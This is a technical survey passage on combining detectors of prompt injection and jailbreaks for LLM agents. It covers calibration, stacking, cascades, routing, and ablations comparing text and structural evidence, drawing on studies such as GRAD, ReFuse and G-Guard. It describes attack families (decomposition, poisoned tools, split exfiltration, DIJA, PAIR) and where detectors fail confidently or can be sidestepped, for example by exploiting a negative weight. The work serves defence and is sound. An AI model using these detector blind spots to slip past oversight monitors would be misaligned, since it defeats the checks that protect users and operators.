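The average tends to be too cautious. If both detectors give 0.90, the average is 0.90, although two separate pieces of evidence should be more convincing than one. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) proves that a weighted average of well-calibrated probabilities is generally not well calibrated and lies too close to the base rate. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) discusses the same weakness and examines remedies, including one that passes the average through a fitted curve. An operator who only compares the average with a threshold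 can move the threshold instead of fitting a curve, because a rising curve doesn't change the order of the sessions.

### Adding and averaging log-odds

A probability of 0.30 means odds of 3 to 7, and 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1. The natural logarithms of these odds, the *log-odds*, are −0.85 and 2.20. Their sum is 1.35, which the logistic function turns back into a probability of 0.79. Adding log-odds is the same as multiplying the odds, which here gives 3/7 × 9 = 27/7.

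This is the product rule of Kittler and colleagues for two equally common classes. It assumes that the scores are calibrated and that they are independent of each other within attacks and within harmless sessions. Under those assumptions, it is also the likelihood-ratio rule. If both detectors respond to the same clue, the rule counts that clue twice.

Averaging the log-odds gives 0.67, or a probability of 0.66. This suits detectors that largely repeat each other, since two identical scores of 0.90 still give 0.90. The average is always half the sum, so summing and averaging the log-odds rank sessions in the same order and have the same AUROC. Averaging probabilities can change the order. For example, it ranks a second session with two scores of 0.62 above the first, while averaging log-odds ranks it below.

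| Rule | Scores 0.30 and 0.90 | Scores 0.62 and 0.62 |
|---|---|---|
| Larger score (flag if either) | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Smaller score (flag if both) | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| Noisy-OR | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Averaged probabilities | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Averaged log-odds | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Added log-odds | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Added log-odds, corrected to 2% attacks | 0.07 | 0.05 |

The last row corrects for *prevalence*, the share of all cases that are attacks. It was 50% in training, but suppose it is 2% in use. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) gives the standard correction, which multiplies the probability of each class by its new share divided by its old share, then rescales the results to sum to 1. For the first session, the multiplication gives 0.794 × 0.02/0.50 = 0.032 for attack and 0.206 × 0.98/0.50 = 0.404 for harmless. The corrected probability of an attack is 0.032/(0.032 + 0.404),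 or about 0.07, so roughly one such session in 14 is an attack.

The developer should make this correction only once, because correcting each score before adding their log-odds counts the rarity of attacks twice. In this example, the corrected scores are 0.009 and 0.155, and adding their log-odds gives a combined score of 0.0016. The general product rule divides out the extra factor.

The correction also assumes that attacks have become rarer but otherwise look the same. It doesn't change the ranking or repair errors in the original score. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that an error in the log-odds stays the same size after the correction. The correction matters when the operator has to decide whether a 7% chance of an attack justifies blocking someone's work.

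### Calibration

A score is *calibrated* if it matches the observed frequency, so that about 90% of the sessions scoring 0.9 are attacks. IBVS totals aren't probabilities. Averaging a total of 8.4 with a text probability of 0.10 gives 4.25, so the text detector hardly affects the result. The same problem can occur less visibly when both scores are between 0 and 1.

In *From Detection to Decision*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier for malicious prompts. The larger version gave the attacks it missed an average attack probability of 0.0107. If the text score in the example were 0.0107 instead of 0.30, its log-odds would be −4.53, and adding the two detectors' log-odds would give a combined probability of 0.09. The graph detector would have to score above 0.989 to bring that back to 0.5. The average of the two probabilities would fall only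 from 0.60 to 0.46, which is the resilience that Kittler and colleagues describe.

*Temperature scaling* is a common remedy for overconfidence. It divides a detector's log-odds by a constant T, which the developer chooses to maximise the probability of the labels in a separate calibration set. A T above 1 moves every score towards 0.5. In the tests by Lan and colleagues, scaling raised the average probability for missed attacks to 0.287. With that as the text score, adding the two detectors' log-odds gives a combined score of 0.78.

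Temperature scaling doesn't change the decisions of a detector used alone at a threshold of 0.5, because every score stays on the same side of 0.5. Prompt Guard 2 still missed 93% of the attacks after scaling. Scaling matters when detectors are combined, because dividing one detector's log-odds by the temperature T changes their weight relative to the other's.

Calibration can also fail on new kinds of attack. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) used direct prompt injections to set thresholds for three released detectors, then kept the same thresholds for other attacks, such as instructions hidden in documents. In every test, the detectors' average confidence that the attacks they missed were harmless was between 0.99 and 1.00.

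Calibration error is usually averaged over all inputs, which can hide this. For one detector, Biswas found an error of 0.062 overall and 0.907 on the attacks alone. The test had 60 attacks and 778 harmless documents, so even a score of zero for every attack would have added at most 60/838, or about 0.07, to the overall error. A developer who plans to add log-odds should check calibration on attacks separately.

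### Stacking

*Stacking* means training a small second model on the scores of the first detectors. The second model is often a logistic regression:

p = σ(b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂)

where z₁ and z₂ are the two log-odds, σ is the logistic function, and the developer fits b, w₁ and w₂ to labelled sessions. Adding log-odds is the special case with b = 0 and both weights equal to 1. If training produces b = 0 and weights of 0.4 for text and 0.9 for the graph, the example session scores 0.84.

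*LogCDM* (2026), which describes a detector of anomalies in system logs, sets out a case where this formula is the best possible rule. The scores have to follow normal distributions with the same spread and correlation in both classes. For two scores measured in standard deviations, the best weights are

w₁ = (d₁ − r d₂) / (1 − r²)  and  w₂ = (d₂ − r d₁) / (1 − r²)

where d₁ and d₂ are the distances between the average attack and the average harmless session on each score, and r is the correlation. Detectors A and B from the earlier example, which catch 80% and 70% of attacks at an FPR of 5%, have distances of 2.49 and 2.17. Those are also their weights if r is 0. At r = 0.5 the weights fall to 1.87 and 1.23, and at r = 0.9 they are 2.81 and −0.36.

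So B can get a negative weight even though it is a decent detector on its own. At that correlation, its score is mainly useful for cancelling noise that it shares with A. A negative weight is risky in security because an attacker could lower the combined score by raising B's score. A developer can prevent this by forbidding negative weights, but the combined detector will then be somewhat less accurate on the training distribution.

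The second model can rely too heavily on a detector that has memorised its training sessions if it is trained on scores for those sessions. Suppose the text detector classifies all of its 1,000 training sessions correctly but only 75% of new ones, while the graph detector classifies 85% correctly in both cases. A second model trained on scores for those 1,000 sessions will put nearly all its weight on the text detector. The combination will then classify about 75% of new sessions correctly, which is worse than the graph detector alone.

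*Max-Margin Stacking and Sparse Regularization for Linear Classifier Combination and Selection* (2011) warns about this kind of overfitting and describes the usual solution, *out-of-fold* predictions. With five folds, the developer splits the 1,000 sessions into five groups of 200, trains copies of both detectors on 800 sessions, and uses them to score the remaining 200. After five rounds, every session has scores from copies that were not trained on it. The developer fits the second model to these scores and normally retrains the detectors on all 1,000 sessions before using them. *Issues in Stacked Generalization* (2011) extends the method from yes-or-no predictions to class probabilities, which preserve the difference between scores of 0.55 and 0.99.

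Random folds are not enough if the data contain near-copies. An attack template with 50 slight rewordings would end up in all five folds, so the detectors could still identify the test examples by having memorised the template in training. *Gate AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026), a vendor's evaluation of its own detector, therefore includes a second check that keeps near-duplicate prompts in the same fold. For agents, the equivalent is to keep all sessions with the same task in the same fold.

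In the comparison of security alerts, stacking caught more attacks than two simpler rules but was worse at ranking attacks above false alarms. The developers trained the second model on three runs and tested it on seven others. It caught 70% of attacks, against 55% for the rarity-weighted noisy-OR and 42% for a rule that multiplied separately estimated likelihood ratios. Its average precision, which measures the quality of the ranking, was 0.77, compared with 0.86 and 0.80 for the other two.

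### Choosing weights and thresholds

Even a weighted average has a weight and a threshold to set, and choosing them on the test data makes the result look too good. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 unrelated settings that all truly miss 10% of attacks. On a test set with 200 attacks, the luckiest setting will appear to miss about 6%. Tuning a single weight causes less bias because neighbouring weights give similar scores, but the bias still favours the combination over detectors that the evaluator didn't tune.

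In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a jailbreak defence at the AI company Anthropic. One of their experiments has this problem. They averaged the log-odds of a separate text classifier and a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the protected model's internal activations. They chose the weight that let the fewest attacks through on the test set. Equal weights did nearly as well for their best pair, so the bias for that pair is probably small.

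Goehausen and Sousa instead use one threshold for all 16 of their benchmarks. They choose it on out-of-fold predictions, taking the threshold with the highest F1 score among those with a false positive rate (FPR) of at most 1%. For some comparisons with rivals, however, they retune the threshold on the same rows they then score, which they acknowledge is "double-dipping".

Thresholds chosen on validation data can still be unstable. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained the same text encoder with five random seeds, and the best validation threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. Goehausen and Sousa got thresholds from 0.20 to 0.65 in five folds, with F1 scores between 98.4% and 98.7%. When nearly all validation scores are close to 0 or 1, almost any threshold between them works equally well, but the choice starts to matter when new data produce scores in the middle. Akinrele and Gowda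 also found that a learned combination of text and structural scores ranked prompts well but did badly at a strict false-alarm limit.

### A fitted combination for diffusion language models

In *Beyond the Prompt*, Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026) used validation data to choose both the weight and the threshold. Their detector, ReFuse, protects diffusion language models. Most language models write one word fragment after another, but a diffusion language model starts with a response made entirely of blanks and fills them in over many steps. It therefore has internal activations for the whole response before it has written any of it.

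ReFuse uses two linear classifiers. One reads the average activation over the prompt, and the other reads the average over the blank response. Both views depend on the same prompt, so the response view is a different way of processing the same data. Neither classifier is a structural detector like a session graph, but the fusion problem is the same. With p_P as the prompt score and p_R as the response score, ReFuse computes

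s = λ p_P + (1 − λ) p_R

and rejects the request if s is at least τ. With λ = 0.5, scores of 0.30 and 0.90 would give the familiar 0.60.

Hazimeh and colleagues tried 99 values of λ from 0.01 to 0.99. For each value, they tried every threshold that split the validation scores differently. They recorded the shares of harmful requests missed and harmless requests rejected at each setting of λ and the threshold. They discarded any setting if another did better on one measure and no worse on the other. The remaining settings form a curve from strict to lenient. They rescaled both axes to run from 0 to 1 and chose the *knee*, the point farthest from a straight line between the curve's ends. They fixed this setting before testing any attacks.

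The validation set had about 205 examples, a tenth of the 2,048. On a test split of the same size, the prompt classifier for one model made about seven errors, so a few validation examples probably determined λ and τ. The harmful examples were plain requests without jailbreaks, which kept the test attacks out of the tuning but meant that the weight was chosen on data where the two views mostly agree.

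The tests covered three models and nine sets of roughly 180 harmful prompts each. An attack succeeded if the detector let it through and the model then complied. XSTest is a set of harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

| Percent | LLaDA-8B: attacks succeed | LLaDA-8B: XSTest refused | LLaDA-1.5: attacks succeed | LLaDA-1.5: XSTest refused | Dream-7B: attacks succeed | Dream-7B: XSTest refused |
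|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.3 | 12.2 | 61.1 | 10.0 | 44.3 | 28.3 |
| Prompt view | 11.3 | 12.2 | 12.3 | 10.6 | 20.3 | 28.3 |
| Response view | 11.6 | 20.0 | 13.1 | 18.9 | 32.4 | 32.8 |
| Flag if either | 3.7 | 20.0 | 4.2 | 19.4 | 15.6 | 32.8 |
| ReFuse | 3.3 | 15.6 | 4.0 | 15.6 | 13.2 | 33.3 |

Most of the gain comes from using both views, whichever rule combines them. On LLaDA-8B, DIJA, an attack that mixes blanks into the prompt, succeeded 63% of the time against the prompt view alone and 6% against the response view alone. PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting the request, succeeded 2% of the time against the prompt view and 30% against the response view. ReFuse, which combines both views, limited DIJA to 9% and PAIR to 1%.

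ReFuse's advantage over flag-if-either is less certain. The difference in successful attacks on LLaDA-8B is about seven prompts out of roughly 1,600. On XSTest, ReFuse refused 28 of 180 prompts and flag-if-either refused 36, but this advantage disappears on Dream-7B. Hazimeh and colleagues report no error bars and describe no comparable threshold search for flag-if-either. They also gave PAIR the combined score to guide its rewriting. After nine rounds, PAIR had succeeded on 11% of the harmful goals.

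### Cascades

In a *cascade*, a later detector receives only the cases that an earlier one left undecided. This saves time or money when the later detector is slow or expensive. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026), for example, divides the range of its structural classifier's scores into thirds. It allows actions that score below 0.33, blocks those that score 0.66 or above, and passes the rest to further checks.

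With the same limits, the outcome in the example depends on which detector runs first. If the text detector does, its score of 0.30 lets the session through without the graph detector running, whereas the graph detector's score of 0.90 would block the session if it ran first. The cascade relies on the earlier detector's errors falling in the undecided band, but the near-certain misses that Biswas measured would fall outside it.

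Sending a fast detector's least certain cases to an LLM judge can be expensive. When Lan and colleagues tried this, the system had to send more than 91% of all inputs to the judge to miss at most 1% of attacks. It also rejected between 41% and 46% of harmless inputs, because the judge was set to miss almost no attacks.

In other cascades, the first detector either clears a case or sends it on, and only the later detector can reject it. If the later detector then decides alone, this is flag-if-both, so the first detector has to send cases on very readily. Cunningham and colleagues set their first threshold so that it caught the vast majority of known attacks. Their first version sent about 10% of traffic to a classifier that used three times as much compute per exchange. The first classifier still accounted for about 77% of the total compute, because it ran on everything.

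They later replaced it with the probe, which needs almost no extra compute because it reuses activations the model has already produced. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the text classifier. The final score for those cases is 0.55 times the probe's log-odds plus 0.45 times the classifier's, so the probe still influences the result. In a month of production traffic, the system refused 0.05% of requests and used about a fortieth of the compute needed to run a large classifier on every exchange.

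### Routing to one expert

A *router* picks the detector best suited to the input. In the example, the result would be either 0.30 or 0.90. Routing works if the type of attack is easier to recognise than the attack itself. That seems doubtful for text and graph detectors, because the router would have to determine, before either detector has run, whether the evidence is in the wording or in the flow of data. An attacker could also try to imitate inputs that the router sends to the weaker detector.

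Hassan, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation*, use routing more cautiously. They have nine text classifiers, each trained on a different dataset, and a router that predicts which dataset a prompt most resembles. The largest dataset has 243 times as many examples as the smallest, so they give examples from small datasets more weight when training the router. Otherwise it might just learn to choose the largest dataset. The system then averages the chosen classifier's score with those of a few randomly chosen classifiers, in case the router was wrong.

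The classifiers have different best thresholds, so Hassan and colleagues subtract each classifier's threshold from its score and add 0.5 before averaging. This moves every threshold to 0.5 but doesn't equalize the spread of the scores. A score of 0.95 from a classifier with a threshold of 0.20 becomes 1.25, so a classifier with a low threshold can raise the average more than one with a high threshold.

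### Joint encoding

All the rules so far combine finished scores, which leave out some of the information in the session. In the earlier payroll example, an agent emails salary figures either to an attacker or to a colleague. If both sessions get the same pair of scores, 0.30 and 0.90, no late-fusion rule can tell them apart. A joint encoder could learn that an outgoing message is suspicious when it carries private data *and* the recipient's address comes from a retrieved file. Song and colleagues train their network on text and relations together for this reason.

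Such a network needs labelled sessions with both kinds of input. Late fusion can instead use a text detector trained on a large collection of prompts and a graph detector trained on a few thousand agent logs. A developer who changes one input may also have to retrain the whole network. Joint training also doesn't guarantee that the network uses both inputs. If a telltale phrase is enough to classify most of the training attacks, the network may learn little about the graph.

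## Ablation experiments: text alone, structure alone and both

An *ablation* experiment removes one part of a detector and measures how much worse the detector performs. If a detector that uses both text and structure outperforms the text-only and structure-only versions, each kind of evidence adds something the other lacks. If it only matches the text-only version, the structure was redundant, at least for those attacks.

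The text-only, structure-only and combined versions of a detector have to be alike in other respects, including how much of a conversation they read. Otherwise, extra turns, a better classifier or more suitable training data could explain the difference in their results. Published comparisons often have at least one of these problems.

### How GRAD encodes text and relations

Song and colleagues come closest to a fair three-way test. They trained joint, text-only and structure-only versions of their detector, GRAD, on the same sessions.

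In the joint version, each operation in a session is a node. A small network converts the first 512 characters of the operation's text into 64 numbers. The node also has 12 entries for permissions, one for its position in the session, and nine for whether certain words occur.

Neighbouring operations always share an edge. A program adds more edges between operations up to five steps apart, using rules based on operation types and textual cues. For example, it can link a memory write to a later read. Each edge has a type, a fixed weight and a short description, which a second small network encodes.

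GRAD rescales these blocks of numbers so that none dominates merely because its values are large, and merges them into one vector per node. It then runs three rounds of message passing. Each message depends on both the neighbour and the edge, so an operation can affect the next step and a later memory read in different ways.

The readout is a weighted average of the final node vectors:

g = Σ α_v h_v / Σ α_v

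where h_v is the vector of node v and α_v is a weight between 0 and 1 that the network computes from h_v. In the payroll example, the email node might get a weight of 0.9 and the other two nodes 0.05 each. The session vector g would then consist mostly of the email node's vector, which by this point includes traces of the private file. A small classifier turns g into a score.

To discourage the network from relying on only one input, Song and colleagues blank out the text of all nodes in a random quarter of training cases and, independently, the permissions and positions in another random quarter. They also train two classifiers, one on the node text and one on the permissions and positions, and discard both after training.

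They tested the blanking on an earlier version of GRAD that read only 192 characters per operation. Without blanking, AUROC fell from 0.966 to 0.943 on decomposition attacks and from 0.873 to 0.748 on a set of risky multi-turn tool tasks, but rose slightly on poisoned tools, from 0.638 to 0.655. Removing the temporary classifiers had less consistent effects, lowering the multi-turn AUROC to 0.802 but slightly improving the other two.

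### GRAD with one input removed

The main ablation covers three datasets. The decomposition test set has 174 attacks and 58 harmless sessions, the poisoned-tool set has 114 and 118, and the multi-turn set has 50 of each. The AUROCs below are averages over three training runs.

| Version | Decomposition | Poisoned tools | Multi-turn tool risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text and structure | 0.972 | 0.776 | 0.866 |
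| Structure only | 0.864 | 0.674 | 0.861 |
| Text only | 0.868 | 0.799 | 0.829 |

On decomposition attacks, a detector given only the text or only the structure ranks a random attack below a random harmless session about 13% of the time. A detector given both does so about 3% of the time. This large improvement is consistent with some of the evidence being in the wording of the operations and some in how they fit together.

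The other two datasets show no such gain. On poisoned tools, the text-only version has a slightly higher AUROC than the joint one, though the difference could easily be due to chance. On the multi-turn set, the joint version performs almost the same as the structure-only one and is not significantly better than either single-input version. With only 100 test sessions and results that vary by 0.04 to 0.06 between training runs, the multi-turn results cannot rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

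The structure-only version also keeps the permissions, positions and operation types, and textual cues help decide which edges exist, so its score of 0.864 on decomposition attacks doesn't come from the shape of the graph alone. A detector without any of this information would probably do worse.

The amount of text matters too. When GRAD read 192 characters per operation instead of 512, the joint version's AUROC on poisoned tools was 0.646, below the structure-only version's 0.674. The shorter window cut off too much of the text, so testing with that window alone could wrongly suggest that text is useless against poisoned tools. On decomposition attacks, the longer window made little difference (0.964 against 0.972).

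A detector can also have a decent AUROC but an unusable threshold. On the multi-turn set, Song and colleagues chose thresholds that flagged 0.4% of harmless sessions in the development data, but the same thresholds flagged 58% of those in the test data.

### Which part of the graph helps

The gain on decomposition attacks could come from GRAD's particular edges, or just from using a model that can relate one step to another. Song and colleagues report several results relevant to this question.

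In an older set of runs, the encoder used only the edges between neighbouring operations. AUROC on decomposition attacks was 0.946, compared with 0.958 for the full encoder and 0.862 for text alone. The order of the operations was therefore enough to produce most of the gain over text alone.

They later compared GRAD with a text model that also reads the operations in order. This sequence model uses a *transformer*, a type of network that can relate any step to any other. They cut off every attack at the proposed harmful action and gave all the models the same 200 characters per step.

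| Model | AUROC, original cases | AUROC, new cases |
|---|---|---|
| GRAD | 0.970 | 0.615 |
| Sequence model | 0.917 | 0.675 |
| Text only | 0.864 | 0.583 |

On the original cases, the sequence model closes half of the gap between text alone and GRAD. GRAD's remaining lead of 0.053 (95% confidence interval 0.020 to 0.091) is unlikely to be due to chance on that test set. But a score based only on session length reaches 0.777. Attacks and harmless sessions in this dataset evidently differ in length, which could help any model that sees the whole session.

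As a stricter test, Song and colleagues froze their trained models and thresholds, then generated 60 new tasks with harmless counterparts. Automatic checks and a review by a separate language model removed 13 tasks before any scoring, which left 47 tasks and 188 cases. GRAD's earlier lead over the sequence model did not reproduce: it now trailed by 0.060, with a confidence interval from 0.115 behind to practically level. It led text alone by 0.032, a difference small enough to be chance.

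At a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless sessions, GRAD caught 43.5% of the new attacks and flagged 34.0% of the new harmless sessions. A language model wrote these cases and no agent carried them out, so they may also be unrepresentative. Still, all three models did badly, which suggests that they had learned much more about the original dataset than about decomposition in general.

The evaluation on the new cases did not include a structure-only version, but an earlier evaluation did. On 665 newly converted decomposition sessions, the joint encoder that read 192 characters scored 0.851 and the structure-only version scored 0.853. So the advantage over structure alone also disappeared on fresh data, although that encoder was older.

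Song and colleagues also removed the edges between operations in the original cases, which lowered AUROC from 0.970 to 0.898. Rewiring the edges at random, while keeping the number of each type and the number at each node, gave 0.959. The drop from removing the edges is clear, but the difference between real and random wiring could be due to chance.

In the payroll example, random wiring might link the calendar, rather than the file, to the email. A detector that depends on tracing where private data went should then fail. GRAD's performance hardly dropped, so it probably gains more from pooling evidence across steps than from following particular paths. The number of edges of each type may also help, since the program adds a memory edge only when a session writes to memory and later reads from it.

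### When the attack changes only the content

GRAD's text-only version beat its structure-only version most clearly on poisoned tools. Zavrak found a similar but larger difference in tool-call traffic, which is due to the attacks in that study.

Suppose an agent looks up a supplier's account number and pays an invoice. In the attacked session, a compromised server returns the attacker's account number instead. In both sessions, a lookup is followed by a payment that uses the returned number, so both have the same data-flow edge. A detector that sees only tool names and edges can't tell them apart. If all attacks were like this, its AUROC would be 0.5, because every pair of attacked and normal sessions would tie.

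The study's main dataset, RAS-Eval, consists largely of attacks like this. It covers 80 tasks, such as managing files or setting alarms, and has 605 harmless and 3,797 attacked sessions. The attacker replaces the arguments of a tool call, the tool's response or both. In one example, the attacker changes "true" to "false" in the response to a safety check.

Zavrak's metadata version has the graph, the tool names, the length of each response and a hash of each call's arguments. A hash is a number computed from a text, here between 0 and 9,999. Changing an argument nearly always changes its hash, but similar arguments get unrelated hashes, so a model learns almost nothing from the hashes that carries over to a new task. The content version keeps the graph but replaces the tool names, lengths and hashes with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise the wording of the arguments and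 responses.

| Classifier | Node information | Uses the graph | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphSAGE | Metadata | Yes | 0.640 |
| GraphSAGE | Text embeddings | Yes | 0.917 |
| GCN | Text embeddings | Yes | 0.902 |
| GAT | Text embeddings | Yes | 0.891 |
| Small neural network | Text embeddings | No | 0.896 |
| Logistic regression | Text embeddings | No | 0.917 |
| Random forest | Text embeddings | No | 0.974 |
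| XGBoost | Text embeddings | No | 0.975 |

GraphSAGE, GCN and GAT are three common designs for graph neural networks. Zavrak tested all the classifiers on tasks absent from their training data, because random splits would have made the results look much better.

Replacing metadata with text raised GraphSAGE's AUROC by 0.277. Adding the graph to the small text-based neural network made far less difference, as GraphSAGE scored 0.021 higher than that network and GAT scored 0.005 lower, while results varied by about 0.01 to 0.02 between training runs. The small network is a fair control because it differs from the graph versions only in lacking message passing.

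The type of classifier mattered more than the graph. Random forest and XGBoost are *tree ensembles*, which combine many decision trees. They scored about 0.08 higher than the small neural network on the same pooled embeddings, even though Zavrak hadn't tuned their settings. Comparing XGBoost on text alone with GraphSAGE on text plus a graph would therefore have made the graph look harmful, while adding a graph and switching to a stronger classifier at the same time would have made it look very useful.

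These experiments don't show whether structure could improve the best text detector. Testing this would require giving XGBoost both the embeddings and some features of the graph, such as whether private data reaches an outgoing message.

The size of text's lead over metadata is also uncertain, because all the attacked sessions come from one language model, glm-4-flash, while the harmless sessions come from eight. Zavrak checked that metadata can't identify glm-4-flash sessions (AUROC 0.41), but the embeddings might pick up the model's writing style. A text detector could then separate some attacks from harmless sessions by that style, which would exaggerate the gap between text and metadata. This problem matters less when comparing text with and without a graph, because both versions use the same embeddings.

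The second dataset, ATBench, has 502 harmless sessions and 497 attacked ones, with attacks that include jailbreaks and indirect injections. GraphSAGE scored 0.762 on it and the random forest scored 0.784. The sessions are short, with a median of two or three tool calls, and a graph with two or three nodes has little structure for message passing to use.

So a text-based detector does better when the attacker changes the content of a normal-looking series of calls. It can still fail, because swapping one plausible account number for another barely changes the wording. Zavrak's detector missed most attacks that altered only the arguments. A structural detector has a better chance when the attack requires an unusual combination of actions, as a decomposition attack often does.

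### How much comes from seeing several turns

Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Latency Fraud Detection Layer for Detecting Adversarial Interaction Patterns*, look for unusual combinations without building a graph. They borrow from systems that detect payment fraud, which judge a purchase partly by what the customer did earlier. Their detector runs before each tool call and scores the session so far with XGBoost, using 42 numbers in five groups:

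- Prompt features describe the current input, such as its length, suspicious keywords and attempts to override instructions.
- Session features count things like retries, denied actions and changes of topic.
- Tool features record which tool the agent proposes to use and whether it fits the request.
- Context features record untrusted content and sensitive files.
- Fraud features track patterns across turns, such as steadily rising risk, a new email recipient, or the number of turns between reading a sensitive file and sending something out.

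The experiments used 12,000 sessions generated from templates, and half of the test sessions were attacks. The attacks belong to four families. *Split exfiltration* reads a sensitive file in one turn and emails it in the next. *Context laundering* puts harmless web requests before the same two steps. *Privilege drift* moves gradually from low-risk to high-risk tools over four turns. *Staged burst* reads several sensitive files in a row and then sends the data out.

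The experiments compared the detector with keyword rules and with logistic regression on embeddings from Qwen3-4B, a language model. One text version uses the current turn, and another uses the last three turns. The last column shows the share of attack sessions that the detector stopped before any harm occurred.

| Detector | AUROC | Precision | Recall | F1 | Attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
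| Keyword rules | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 68% |
| Text, current turn | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 15% |
| Text, last three turns | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 77% |
| 42 features | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 92% |

*Precision* is the share of alarms triggered by real attacks, and *recall* is the true-positive rate. Recall is low partly because every stage of an attack session is labeled as an attack, including an opening web request that looks harmless.

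Most of the lead over the single-turn text detector comes from seeing several turns. Giving the text detector three turns closes 0.45 of the 0.50 gap in F1, 0.09 of the 0.12 gap in AUROC, and 62 of the 77 percentage points in attacks stopped. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that single-turn detectors were bound to fail, because they designed the attacks so that no single prompt would reveal an attack.

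The remaining lead has several possible explanations besides structure. The fraud features cover the whole session, while attacks in two of the four families last longer than the three-turn window. The structured detector's inputs also include which tool the agent is about to use and whether a recipient or file path is absent from the harmless training sessions, while the single-turn text detector gets only the prompt and any retrieved content. The two methods also use different classifiers. In Zavrak's study, switching from logistic regression to XGBoost on the same text embeddings raised AUROC by 0.058, about twice the 0.03 that separates the best two detectors here.

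The two detectors also run at different operating points. For every 1,000 attack stages in the test data, the three-turn text detector catches about 550 and raises about 6 false alarms, while the structured detector catches about 660 and raises about 73. Lowering the text detector's threshold until it raised as many false alarms as the structured detector would let it catch more attacks. F1 and the share of attacks stopped don't show how much of the gap would remain.

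The structured detector does have a practical advantage in speed. It took 4.6 milliseconds per decision on an ordinary processor, while the text detectors took about 43 milliseconds on a graphics card.

Yu and colleagues describe the results for each attack family only in general terms. The single-turn text detectors failed on all four families. The keyword rules caught sensitive filenames but largely missed the multi-turn families. This is hard to reconcile with the rules stopping 68% of attacks overall, since every family lasts at least two turns. Perhaps the rules miss the earlier steps of many attacks but stop them when the agent tries to open a sensitive file.

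### Removing groups of features

Yu and colleagues then trained their detector on each group of features alone, and on all the features except that group. In these runs, the detector trained on all 42 features had an AUROC of 0.96 and an F1 of 0.81.

| Group | AUROC, alone | F1, alone | AUROC, without it | F1, without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Session | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.65 |
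| Tool | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| Context | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| Fraud | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.68 |

They conclude that the fraud features contribute most and that the prompt, tool and context features are largely redundant. The first claim is plausible, since the fraud group has the best results alone and removing it lowers the share of attacks stopped from 94% to 76%, the largest drop for any group. However, removing the session features lowers F1 more than removing the fraud features does.

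The prompt features don't look redundant either. Removing them lowers AUROC by 0.04, exactly as much as removing the fraud features. The detector ranks sessions better with the prompt features even though they are fairly crude measures of wording and the attacks were meant to be invisible in single prompts. This result supports combining text with structure more than Yu and colleagues' own interpretation does.

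The whole table warrants caution for two reasons. First, the detector with all 42 features has an F1 of 0.81 here but 0.76 in the main comparison, although it is nominally the same detector. That gap is as large as its lead over the three-turn text detector. Second, the fraud features closely match the attack templates. One measures bursts of risky actions, another detects steadily rising privileges and a third measures the delay between reading and sending, and each corresponds to a family in the test data. Real attackers may not follow the patterns these features were written to detect.

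A better comparison would give a text model the whole session, including the proposed tool calls, and use the same type of classifier for the text and the structured features. If the structured features still did better at the same false-positive rate, their advantage would have to come from how they represent the session.

### Graphs built from a conversation

G-Guard, Huang and colleagues' detector of multi-turn jailbreaks, builds a graph that links a user's successive questions through the concepts they share. It also retrieves a similar question from a labelled database and adds it to the graph.

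Huang and colleagues remove only this retrieval step in their ablation. Both versions keep the graph, so the experiment measures the value of a labelled example.

| Test data | Accuracy without retrieval | Accuracy with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Questions generated with ChatGPT | 0.80 | 0.96 |

The perfect scores on HarmBench mean little. Accuracy equals recall for every method tested on it, as happens when a test set contains only attacks. On such a set, a detector that flagged everything would also score 1.00. JailbreakBench is roughly balanced, and there the graph without retrieval classifies 53% of cases correctly, barely better than chance. If the graph captures how harmful intent builds up over a conversation, it should have helped more.

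The retrieval result may be inflated by overlap between the database and the test conversations. Both draw on HarmBench, JailbreakBench and questions written by GPT-4o. Huang and colleagues made the test conversations by expanding single questions into several turns, and they don't describe keeping those questions out of the database. If an original question was in the database, G-Guard could look it up together with its label.

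The text baselines did much worse. Llama Guard and WildGuard, two published safety classifiers, caught between 0% and 2% of the attacks. Huang and colleagues gave them only the user's side of the conversation, which is also all G-Guard reads. But unlike G-Guard, they didn't have the labelled database and weren't trained for this task. The comparison lacks a text classifier trained on the same conversations, with the retrieved question added to its input.

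Huang and colleagues also lengthened the conversations from 5 turns to 10, and G-Guard lost little accuracy. They present this as a test of graph construction. The result shows that the complete system can handle longer conversations, but a text classifier that read the whole conversation might have handled them too.

### A graph of one prompt

*GuardNet* (Forough, Maheri and Haddadi, 2025) builds a graph from a single prompt. The nodes are the prompt's word fragments. Edges connect neighbouring fragments, grammatically related words, and fragments that an encoder called Longformer treats as relevant to each other. Longformer also supplies each node's vector. It stays fixed during training, which updates only the graph network on top of it.

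Everything in this graph comes from the prompt, so it can help only by changing how that text is processed. Even that may add little, because Longformer has already mixed information between fragments, and one set of edges only records which fragments it mixed most strongly. The grammatical edges are more independent because they come from a separate sentence parser.

GuardNet's F1 scores were between 0.948 and 0.998 on three datasets of automatically generated attacks. The comparison method, TextDefense, measures how unevenly importance is spread across the words of a prompt and flags unusual patterns. It scored between 0.664 and 0.791. On one dataset it caught 98% of attacks but had an accuracy of only 50%, so it must have flagged nearly all the harmless prompts too.

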